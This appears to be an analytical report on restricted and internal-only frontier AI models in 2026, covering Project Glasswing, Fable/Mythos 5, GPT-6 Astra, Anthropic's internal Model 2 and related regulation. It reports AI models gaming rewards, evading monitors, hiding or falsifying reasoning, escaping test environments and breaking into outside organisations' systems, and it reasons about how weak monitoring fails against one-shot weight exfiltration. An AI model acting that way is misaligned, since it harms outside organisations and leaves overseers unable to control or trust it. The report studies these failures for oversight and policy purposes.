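Members of a Discord group outside the programme told Bloomberg that they had gained access to the model on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Brew (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of Bloomberg's report, the group used leaked information about Anthropic's earlier practices to guess the model's location. The group used the model continuously, though reportedly not for attacks, and still had access when the story came out about two weeks later. Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

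This was a serious failure of a restriction on who could use the model. The group apparently did no harm, but that was its own choice. Since the weights never left Anthropic's control, the company could at least fix the restriction.

The danger also grows with the programme. If each of 50 partners had an independent 2% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

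If each partner independently had a 2% chance of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak among 200 partners would be 98%. Nobody knows the true rate, but a developer that keeps adding users should expect leaks and needs monitoring that detects unfamiliar users as well as dangerous requests.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By 22 May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

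Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic had itself scanned over 1,000 projects with the model, which flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were high or critical. Maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the estimated 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

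Later counts look very different from one another, mainly because they measure different things.

| Date in 2026 | What the count covers | Found | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 | 75 |
| Around early September | All findings in Anthropic's public records | 26,153 | 202 |
| 6 October | Verified flaws from a partner survey and Anthropic's own scans | About 135,000 | Over 9,300 patches |
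| 9 November | All findings in Anthropic's public records | 37,966 | 217 |

The September and November counts come from a security company and appear in Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The October figures are Anthropic's, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*.

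*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presents the 217 fixes as the result of the whole project. This is too harsh because it omits what partners repaired in their own software. The partner survey covered only 33 organisations, and Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher.

The 217 fixes are 0.6% of the findings, but most of the findings had not reached a maintainer. By September, Anthropic had reported about 2,300 flaws to maintainers, excluding those it had withdrawn, and maintainers had fixed 202 of them, or 9%. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws at the time, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. The trend is discouraging on either count, because Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings between September and November and recorded 15 more fixes.

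Some of the unfixed flaws may not matter much. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's contractors had agreed with the model far more often in April. Maintainers may play down flaws in their own work, but they know whether an attacker could reach the faulty code.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a fantastic public-relations move, complained about the lack of detail, and found something "fishy" in figures that outsiders could not check. Anthropic's public records have since made some checks possible, and these have revealed discrepancies.

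VulnCheck also traced 442 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, to Anthropic, and knew of only two that attackers had used. This could mean defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, or that attackers had little interest in them.

#### Does slow patching defeat the purpose?

Because patching was slow, the head start protected much less open-source software than the number of findings suggests. A slow start to repairs can be a reason for Anthropic to wait longer before releasing the model, since an attacker with access to it would look for unrepaired flaws. It is a reason to release the model sooner only if repairs have almost stopped or attackers have the same ability without it.

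The backlog of unrepaired flaws is itself dangerous, because anyone who stole it would have a list of thousands of possible ways into other people's software. Finding flaws faster than people can repair them makes that list longer.

Anthropic now expects other people's models to find the same flaws. For serious flaws that it reports from 1 January 2027, it will normally publish the flaw after 30 days instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Once a patch exists, it will wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45. The longest normal wait for a serious flaw therefore falls from 135 days to 60. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as that used in critical infrastructure.

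Some serious vulnerability reports have already passed the old 90-day limit without publication, and Anthropic is giving the software's maintainers 30 more days. The prospect of publication may push a slow maintainer to act, but if the maintainer has no time to fix the flaw, publishing the report shows attackers where to look.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one model in two forms

On 9 June, Anthropic released a successor to Mythos Preview as two versions with the same weights. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which has classifiers for dangerous topics. Only Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which lacked the cyber safeguards.

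When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. The classifiers also cover work on building frontier AI models. Anthropic's apps notify the user of the switch, which Anthropic reported happened in under 5% of sessions. A programmer whose harmless request is flagged still gets a fairly good answer, so Anthropic could set the classifiers to flag many doubtful requests. Biologists were affected most, because Opus 4.8 handled most of their questions.

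Anthropic can also switch off one safeguard at a time. It planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry blocks but with the cyber block still in place.

#### What had changed since April

Mythos 5 was no less dangerous than Mythos Preview, and it was slightly better at exploit development. Anthropic justified the release by pointing to new safeguards, including classifiers that kept Fable 5 from making any progress on cyberattacks in tests where nobody tried to bypass them. If the classifiers work, a criminal who buys access to Fable 5 gets only the cyber capabilities of Opus 4.8, which was already on sale.

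Anthropic also tested whether people could get around the model's safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak does so for a whole class of forbidden tasks. Outside testers offered rewards found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but AISI made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic concluded that it probably couldn't prevent universal jailbreaks completely, so it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch. It also began keeping all traffic on the model for 30 days to investigate attacks.

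This is good evidence that an ordinary criminal would struggle, but weaker evidence about what happens after release, because 500 people who each spend two hours on a jailbreak will match the 1,000 hours in one evening.

The timing also invites suspicion. On 2 June, one week before the launch, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that Anthropic had not yet built robust enough safeguards and knew of no other developer that had. Anthropic may have finished its tests in those seven days, or the statement may have been out of date when it appeared. Commercial pressure could also have influenced the decision. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because Anthropic had promised to wait for safeguards that "reliably prevent misuse" but had not said how it would measure this.

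Defenders clearly had not finished patching when their head start ended. Less than three weeks before the release, maintainers had patched only one in seven of the serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. The release therefore depended almost entirely on the classifiers.

Wider use also created risks that classifiers for cyber and biology requests do not address. In the system card, Anthropic added two ways a misaligned model could do harm once it was generally available. It could undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

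#### The 18-day suspension

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Amazon researchers found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular program and fix any flaws. The model identified several flaws and, in one case, wrote code that showed how to exploit one.

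*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the narrow jailbreak of Fable 5 gave attackers nothing new. It reports that much weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. According to the paper, no frontier developer could release anything if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model.

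That objection is convincing if these tests were fair, although Anthropic ran them itself and had a strong interest in the result. A safeguard can fail without revealing anything dangerous, particularly if the developer has blocked many harmless requests as a safety margin. But the government also had reason to be cautious, because it couldn't know on the first day whether the same trick would work on more dangerous requests.

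Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 after an approval on 26 June, but many other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, were still waiting. Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

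Anthropic has since proposed that companies score jailbreaks on how much more they let an attacker do than existing tools do, how many kinds of attack they allow, how much skill they take to use, and how easy they are to find. Anthropic says Amazon's method would score low on the first criterion. A scale agreed in advance could have shortened the dispute if the government had accepted at least one party's measurements.

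The suspension also showed how easily a developer that keeps the weights can reverse a release. Anthropic withdrew a model from hundreds of millions of people in one evening, but the defenders who relied on Mythos 5 lost access at the same time as everyone else.

Anthropic kept the arrangement for the next versions. On 1 September, it put Fable 5.1 on general sale and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

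### GPT-6 Astra, a Critical model on sale

OpenAI took the same general approach with GPT-6 Astra in September. It started with a small group of testers, then planned to give more defenders access to the advanced cyber functions through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI relied on several layers of protection. In its tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra itself refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra didn't refuse them all, OpenAI also needed classifiers that check requests and answers. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky.

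Vetting users doesn't prevent harm that nobody asked for, such as a model breaking into a computer system while doing a harmless job. OpenAI therefore monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, and can stop a task automatically. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may have to approve the next action, whereas a task run through the API stops.

Models can sometimes evade these monitors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra controlled its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and was less likely to include incriminating details in it. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI still released the model because it had seen evasion mostly under such instructions and found Astra better behaved overall.

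#### Why the ratings and the releases differ

Mythos Preview and Astra seem to have received each other's treatment.

| | Mythos Preview, April | GPT-6 Astra, September |
|---|---|---|
| Published rating | Catastrophic risk low | Cyber capability Critical |
| ExploitBench | Full success on 21 of 41 flaws | Perfect score |
| Cyber safeguards for the public | Not ready | Judged sufficient |
| Public access | None | Yes, without the most advanced cyber functions |

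Anthropic's rating left out cyberattacks and OpenAI's did not account for safeguards, so neither measured how much harm the public could do with the version it would get, which was the risk that mattered for release.

The ExploitBench results may exaggerate the difference between the models, since OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data included some of the vulnerabilities in the test. On 20 newer vulnerabilities, Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also exploited two previously unknown ones. It seems very unlikely that OpenAI released Astra because it was less dangerous than Mythos Preview.

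OpenAI may accept more risk than Anthropic does. But only two months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic itself released a slightly stronger model, which a difference between the two companies' attitudes to risk can't explain. Better safeguards are the most natural explanation, though competition had also increased. By September, OpenAI also knew that a Mythos-class model with classifiers had been on sale for most of the summer, apparently without a disaster.

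### Who gets the restricted version

Restricted release lets a private company decide who can defend themselves with the best tools. Glasswing's first partners were mostly large American technology firms, several of which sell security products or compete with Anthropic's customers. Tech Brew pointed out that the Discord group got access to Mythos Preview before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, did.

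Starting with large firms is reasonable if the aim is to protect as many people as possible. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. A repair to Linux or Chrome also protects a small hospital once the hospital installs it. But it doesn't fix flaws in the appointment system that a local contractor wrote for that hospital, and no partner has any reason to inspect that system.

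Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Its programme had admitted about 200 organisations, at most one in a thousand of those. The others could use weaker models, and in three weeks customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. Such models help with ordinary flaws, but smaller defenders still can't check their software against the attacks that only the strongest models can write.

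In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger programme with three levels of access.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reported flaws |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks on systems, to test them | Organisations only |
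| Specialized | Tests of power grids, flight systems and bank transfers, with the fewest restrictions | A small group that Anthropic vets with the US government |

This answers part of the objection, because a small team can now apply under published conditions instead of waiting for an invitation. A volunteer who maintains an important program can get help with defence without also being allowed to use the model to attack power grids. But a talented beginner has no record of reported flaws, and Anthropic still judges every application. An independent panel could hear appeals from rejected applicants with little added security risk.

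Defenders outside the United States also risk losing access suddenly. The US government helps choose the members of the highest level, and in June it showed that it could bar every foreign national from a model within hours. A European electricity company that builds its defences around Mythos could lose the model that quickly, while attackers would keep whatever they had already found.

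## Models kept for use inside the company

When a company withholds a model from the public, its own staff usually keep using it. Anthropic's employees worked with Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement. By August 2026 they were relying heavily on a somewhat stronger model, "Model 2", which the company did not plan to release at all.

Withholding a model keeps criminals among the public from using it, but does much less about what the model might do, or what might happen to it, inside the company.

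| Danger | Effect of withholding the model |
|---|---|
| Misuse by the public | Removes most of it, as long as the access controls work |
| Theft of the weights | Leaves it |
| Errors in the company's own systems | Leaves it |
| Harm that the model does during tests or internal work | Leaves it |
| Faster development of successors | Leaves it at the company, and may slow it elsewhere |
| Too little outside scrutiny | Makes it worse |
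| A capability gap between the company and everyone else | Makes it worse |

If a developer withholds a model because it might be misaligned but keeps using it internally, the larger part of the risk may remain. In its August risk report, Anthropic claimed that a misaligned model was less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through the company's own, because customers run less of the relevant work and give the models less freedom.

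### Theft and mistakes

A thief gains at least as much from stealing a model that isn't on sale as from stealing one that is, because nobody can buy access to it. In early April, around the time it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. The model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and employees were running more autonomous agents than the company's access controls could handle. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company responded by moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, cutting the number of accounts with standing access to the weights, and setting its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default.

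These measures also guard against the model copying its own weights to an outside computer. thezvi was not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from doing this. He also rejected the company's argument that it could probably limit the harm if one did, and saw no reason to doubt that an escape by Model 2 would be quite bad.

The company can also make mistakes. For eleven months, until April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off the classifier blocks on dangerous biological information. This affected about 50,000 outside contractors and 133 million exchanges, according to 吕 (2026) in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The setting also switched off logging, so normal monitoring missed the problem. A later review found no evidence of misuse, though missing logs make misuse harder to find. The Next Web's *Anthropic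 ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious disclosure in the August report, ahead of the change in the misalignment rating.

The public version of Claude kept its classifiers throughout. The gap was in internal use, where companies routinely relax safeguards so that staff and contractors can work. A withheld model is used only internally. thezvi's commentary on the August report also lists a case where unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources with nobody monitoring them.

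Mistakes in training can affect later models too. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. It had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company also found that it had accidentally trained on some models' written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide its thinking. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks.

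Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, to see what could happen if nobody fixed such tasks. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it repeatedly tried to get around monitoring. None of the several public Anthropic models put through the same cybersecurity simulations misbehaved as badly. These tasks were far more concentrated in the experiment than they are in real training, so the results show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it happens.

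#### Whether the company would notice

Anthropic's argument that it would catch a misaligned model at work inside the company has four steps. The model would probably have to make several attempts, many of them would happen where the company monitors, the monitoring would catch at least one, and staff would then deal with it. If monitoring has a 30% chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one in ten is

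1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

So even weak monitoring can work well against a model that makes repeated attempts. It works badly against an action that has to succeed only once, such as copying the weights, because the first attempt goes unnoticed 70% of the time. The attempts also may not be independent. If they all happen in a part of the system that nobody monitors, making more of them doesn't raise the chance of detection.

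Anthropic did have such a blind spot. It was monitoring its internal coding agents, and it put sandboxes or classifiers around the most autonomous ones. But for most test runs, it reviewed only a sample after the fact. thezvi also objected that a dangerous attempt might look much like the minor misbehaviour that Anthropic already detects and tolerates.

### Model 2

Anthropic disclosed two internal models in the August report. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and the company did not expect to use it widely. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios reported that staff used both Mythos 5 and Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data.

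The clearest measured gain was on CoBench, a set of 449 real research problems from Anthropic's own work. As 吕 reported, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic estimates that a system that could fully replace its technical staff would score at least 85%.

If each problem is scored as either solved or unsolved, the 12.5-point gap is about 56 problems, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But Mythos Preview had scored 54.8%, more than its successor Mythos 5, and the gain over that best earlier score is only 8 points.

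Model 2 scored about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on a broader index of capabilities, with a wide margin of error. thezvi estimated that this gap equaled about a month of normal progress. He suspected that the index understated the model's abilities, because Anthropic may not have trained it in general skills that its staff didn't need. Anthropic described a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, but one much smaller than the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

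#### Why it stayed inside

Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release", and that Model 2 was one of them. Others gave different explanations.

Xataka's *Anthropic ha construido un modelo mejor que Mythos* presents Model 2 as a model that Anthropic thought too powerful to release to the public. The article quotes nobody at Anthropic saying this, and it reports that the company had not found Model 2 to be less aligned than Mythos 5. thezvi thought the model might be too dangerous to release, but he also suggested that it might be highly specialised for internal work, or that Anthropic might not want to speed up its rivals. Specialisation fits the scores well, since the model improved much more on Anthropic's own research problems than on the general index.

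A release may also have earned little. 吕 cites figures from the payments company Ramp, in which Claude Fable 5 accounted for only 11.4% of business spending on Anthropic's models. If most customers are content with cheaper models, few will pay for one that is slightly better than the best already available.

The disclosure has been read as a message to investors before Anthropic's stock-market debut, since having a stronger model in reserve suggests that the company is still ahead. This could explain why Anthropic talked about Model 2, but not why it withheld the model. It also doesn't fully explain the disclosure, because the company's policy requires risk reports to cover internal models that pose significant extra risks.

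The company's explanation is plausible for a model with such modest gains, but it is less reassuring because staff were using Model 2 in everyday work rather than treating it as an experiment. According to Xataka, Anthropic had not run its full set of tests on the model because it did not intend to release it.

### Faster successors and a wider gap

A model that writes code and produces training data helps build the next model. Anthropic judged that AI had considerably accelerated its research, but to less than twice the pace it would have had without AI. Withholding a model from the public doesn't slow this research, and may free up chips for it that would otherwise serve customers.

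If a company's internal models make its research 50% faster than a rival's, its lead grows by six months every year. That is a large gain, since Dario Amodei estimates that the leading US companies are usually no more than a few months apart. In August, while OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra, an AI analyst known as ChrisGPT told Axios that Anthropic would most likely reach artificial general intelligence first if it alone refused to pause internally.

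Releasing the model would narrow the gap, which concentrates power in a company whose staff nobody elected. But other developers could then use the model to speed up their own research, leaving everyone less time for safety work. The choice probably mattered little for Model 2, because it was only slightly ahead of Mythos 5. It would matter much more for a model several releases ahead of anything on sale.

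The public can already see some results from unreleased models. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. Mathematicians can check these proofs without access to the models, but they have no similar way to check what an internal model contributed to the code and training data of its successor.

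A withheld model's faults can also reach the public through the training data it writes. If Model 2 writes subtly bad data and nobody notices, the next Claude may learn from it, and Anthropic may sell that Claude to millions of people. The company's misalignment assessment lists a model doing this on purpose as one of eight dangers, but the data could do harm even if the model wrote it by mistake.

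### Tests that reached real organisations

In the summer of 2026, AI models being tested broke into or interfered with outside organisations' systems several times. Few of these models were on general sale.

| Incident | Outcome | Release status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber test, July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Unreleased |
| Tests of Claude models, disclosed on 30 July | Models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems | One internal model; Mythos 5, for chosen partners only; Opus 4.7, on general sale |
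| AISI's test of Mythos 5, disclosed on 4 August | The model took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations | For chosen partners only |

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) also attributes one of the three Anthropic break-ins to an unreleased model. The Claude models in these tests ran without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their capabilities. The tested copy of Opus 4.7 therefore lacked protections that a version on general sale would have had.

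The incidents show that a model can hurt outsiders before it has any customers, if it has an internet connection and its test is badly enclosed. Deciding not to sell a model is therefore not enough to contain it. This isn't an argument for releasing models instead of withholding them, because a responsible developer would have to run the same dangerous tests before a release.

Anthropic attributed its own incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models. The models' reasoning may have led them to wrongly conclude that real systems were simulated, and they would do harm to finish a narrow task. The company paused outside testers' cyber tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. It then built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to leave a test environment. It also asked outside testers to check that each environment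 is sealed and to tell the model explicitly what is off limits.

In Congress, a group led by the Texas congressman Greg Casar wanted more than a summary. In a letter of 10 August, they complained that Anthropic had not released the logs and that the break-ins had happened without the company's knowledge (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). A follow-up letter from Casar's office listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including which internal systems a compromised model could reach, whether anybody had warned the company beforehand, and how close a model had come to obtaining money. The question about internal systems is probably the most important for a withheld model, and outsiders cannot answer it themselves.

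### The dispute over the Mythos disclosure

An internal model has no public users to report problems, so outsiders learn about it mainly from what its developer publishes. On 7 April, 42 days after giving its staff access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic published its discussion of how the model changed the analysis in the latest risk report.

*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this was probably too late. Under version 3.0 of the policy, which applied at the time, Anthropic had to publish a discussion in either of these cases:

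- when it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in the last risk report
- within 30 days of determining that an internal model posed "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models".

The argument about public deployment is the more convincing one. In the system card of 7 April, Anthropic cited the duty that applies when it releases a much more capable model, although only selected organisations were getting access. So a restricted release can apparently count as a public deployment. But many launch partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks, and according to the post, there is no principled reason to count the later group and not the earlier one. Anthropic could reply that the earlier access was a research programme and the April one a launch. This reply isn't absurd, because the policy did not define public deployment,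 but accepting it would let a company give a model to some of the world's largest technology firms without triggering the duty.

The 30-day rule is harder to apply because the period starts only when Anthropic determines that the model poses significant extra risks, and the policy set no deadline for that decision. If the period had started when staff got the model on 24 February, it would have ended around 25 March. The model's misalignment rating, "very low, but higher than for previous models", doesn't show whether the increase was significant. The post's author thought the wording too ambiguous to say whether the company should have applied the rule. When the author asked Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's own models, it answered that there was a strong case that the company should have.

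A company can hardly miss a deadline if it also decides when the countdown starts. Making the determination before internal deployment begins, as the post suggests, would fix this. It would also have been better in this case, because the danger was sabotage by a model already in use inside the company, and a risk discussion that comes six weeks later can't inform the decision to use the model there.

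The author doubted that the details mattered much for the risk of human extinction, but worried about a company that couldn't follow its own checklist. That seems fair. The delay was short, and Anthropic did publish a long discussion, but for a model like Model 2, such a discussion may be almost all the public ever gets. Outside review of the August report also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. thezvi noted in August that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review but had not. METR reviewed the misalignment section in October.

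### Staff who think some models can't be released

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The article relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates.

According to these sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and in internal tests the models have become difficult or impossible to control. The sources said some of the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them, and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the problems could be fixed. Several feared that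 executives would put profit ahead of safety.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that Anthropic's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models, and that the company might slow down or hold models back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage.

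The article is hard to weigh as evidence. Two dozen people is a lot for one news story but a small fraction of the companies' staff, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. The article also gives no test results on how often the models escape control. But some of it agrees with what the companies have published. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-6 Astra controlled its written reasoning better than its predecessor did, and Anthropic had described its models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a task.

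If the sources are right, keeping the models inside the company is a poor solution, because a model that its developer can't control in a test is also dangerous when it works on the developer's own code. Employees who oppose further training have noticed this, and their position is more consistent than the proposal to reserve such models for internal use.

Mills reported that some people see a compromise in the companies keeping their best models to themselves and selling products built with them, for example in science and mathematics. This would share some of the benefits without giving attackers access to the models. It would also make the capability gap permanent and leave the risks of theft and sabotage unchanged.

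### What the rules require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusual in addressing internal use directly. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of these risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

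The law is limited in several ways. A developer doesn't have to publish a report on an individual model unless it makes the model available to others. The summaries go to the state, not the public. A loss of control counts as a reportable safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Most break-ins like those of the summer would therefore not be reportable, unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law also doesn't require a developer to stop using a model whose risk is too high.

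The European Union's AI Act focuses more on models that are sold. Companies that put the most powerful general-purpose models on the European market must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act's preamble excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It is unclear whether this exclusion covers Model 2, because nobody outside Anthropic can use the model, but it produces code and data that may end up in products that Europeans buy.

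The EU's voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, goes further. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before sale, and to guard against insider threats and models that try to copy themselves. Because the code exists to help companies comply with the Act, it is unclear how much of it applies to a model that a company never intends to sell.

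Anthropic's proposals have moved toward covering internal use. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called on developers to secure their whole development environment against threats from outside and inside the company. It also proposed letting the government block the deployment of models with a significant risk of catastrophe. If deployment means release, that power would not have applied to Model 2.

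In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had long supported mandatory risk assessments for commercially released models. The limits he now wants on how fast AI improves itself only make sense if someone assesses models before internal deployment. By the time a company sells a model that can design its own successor, the successor may already be in training, so a regulator who examined only the models on sale could be too late to enforce the limits.

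### Whether internal models should meet the same standard

The simplest rule would be to hold a withheld model to the same standard as a released one. In Saachi Jain's account of GPT-6.1 Astra, however, OpenAI sets an especially high standard for models it gives to users, which suggests a lower one for models it withholds. Both positions are partly right, because the release standard combines safeguards against different dangers.

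It is reasonable to set a lower standard for misuse safeguards inside the company. Employees are known and accountable, and there are far fewer of them than customers. Some need a version without refusals, because a safety team can't measure how well a model writes exploits if a classifier blocks every attempt. Requiring all internal copies to have the misuse classifiers a public release would need would make the tests worse without protecting many people.

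For misalignment and theft, the internal standard should be at least as high as the standard for public release. An agent at the developer may be able to change the training data, the monitoring, or the tests the company will use to judge the next model, while a customer's agent can usually damage only that customer's systems and whatever it can reach from them. If customers run 1,000 jobs for every internal job, but an internal failure does 5,000 times as much harm, then at the same failure rate the internal jobs carry five times as much expected harm in total.

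A lower standard for internal use also gives companies a bad incentive. A model that fails the requirements for release can still be very useful for research, so a company may keep it and use it to build a better one. The public would be safer from the withheld model, but the company's most powerful systems would be the ones that had passed the fewest tests.

The best objection to a uniform standard is that it would be impractical. Developers train many experimental versions, and fully assessing each one would be expensive and mostly pointless. Some faults also appear only in use, so a company that had to rule out every fault before any internal use could never start using a model. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, for example, missed the reckless behaviour that staff later saw in their daily work.

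Both problems become manageable if the duty depends on what a model can reach and how much people rely on it. An experimental version in a sealed environment needs little more than a check that the environment is sealed. Once a model can change the company's code or training data, or works for long periods without supervision, the company should assess its alignment and security as thoroughly as it would before selling it. Anthropic's policy already includes a version of this idea by requiring risk reports to cover internal models that do large-scale, fully autonomous research. That requirement takes effect late, though, because a model can do a great deal of damage before its work is fully autonomous.

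Model 2 met this criterion long before anyone asked whether to sell it. Xataka doesn't say which tests Anthropic left out. If they measured how well the model resists misuse by criminals, the omission did little harm. But Anthropic should have run any tests for sabotage, concealment or reckless behaviour before staff started to rely on the model.
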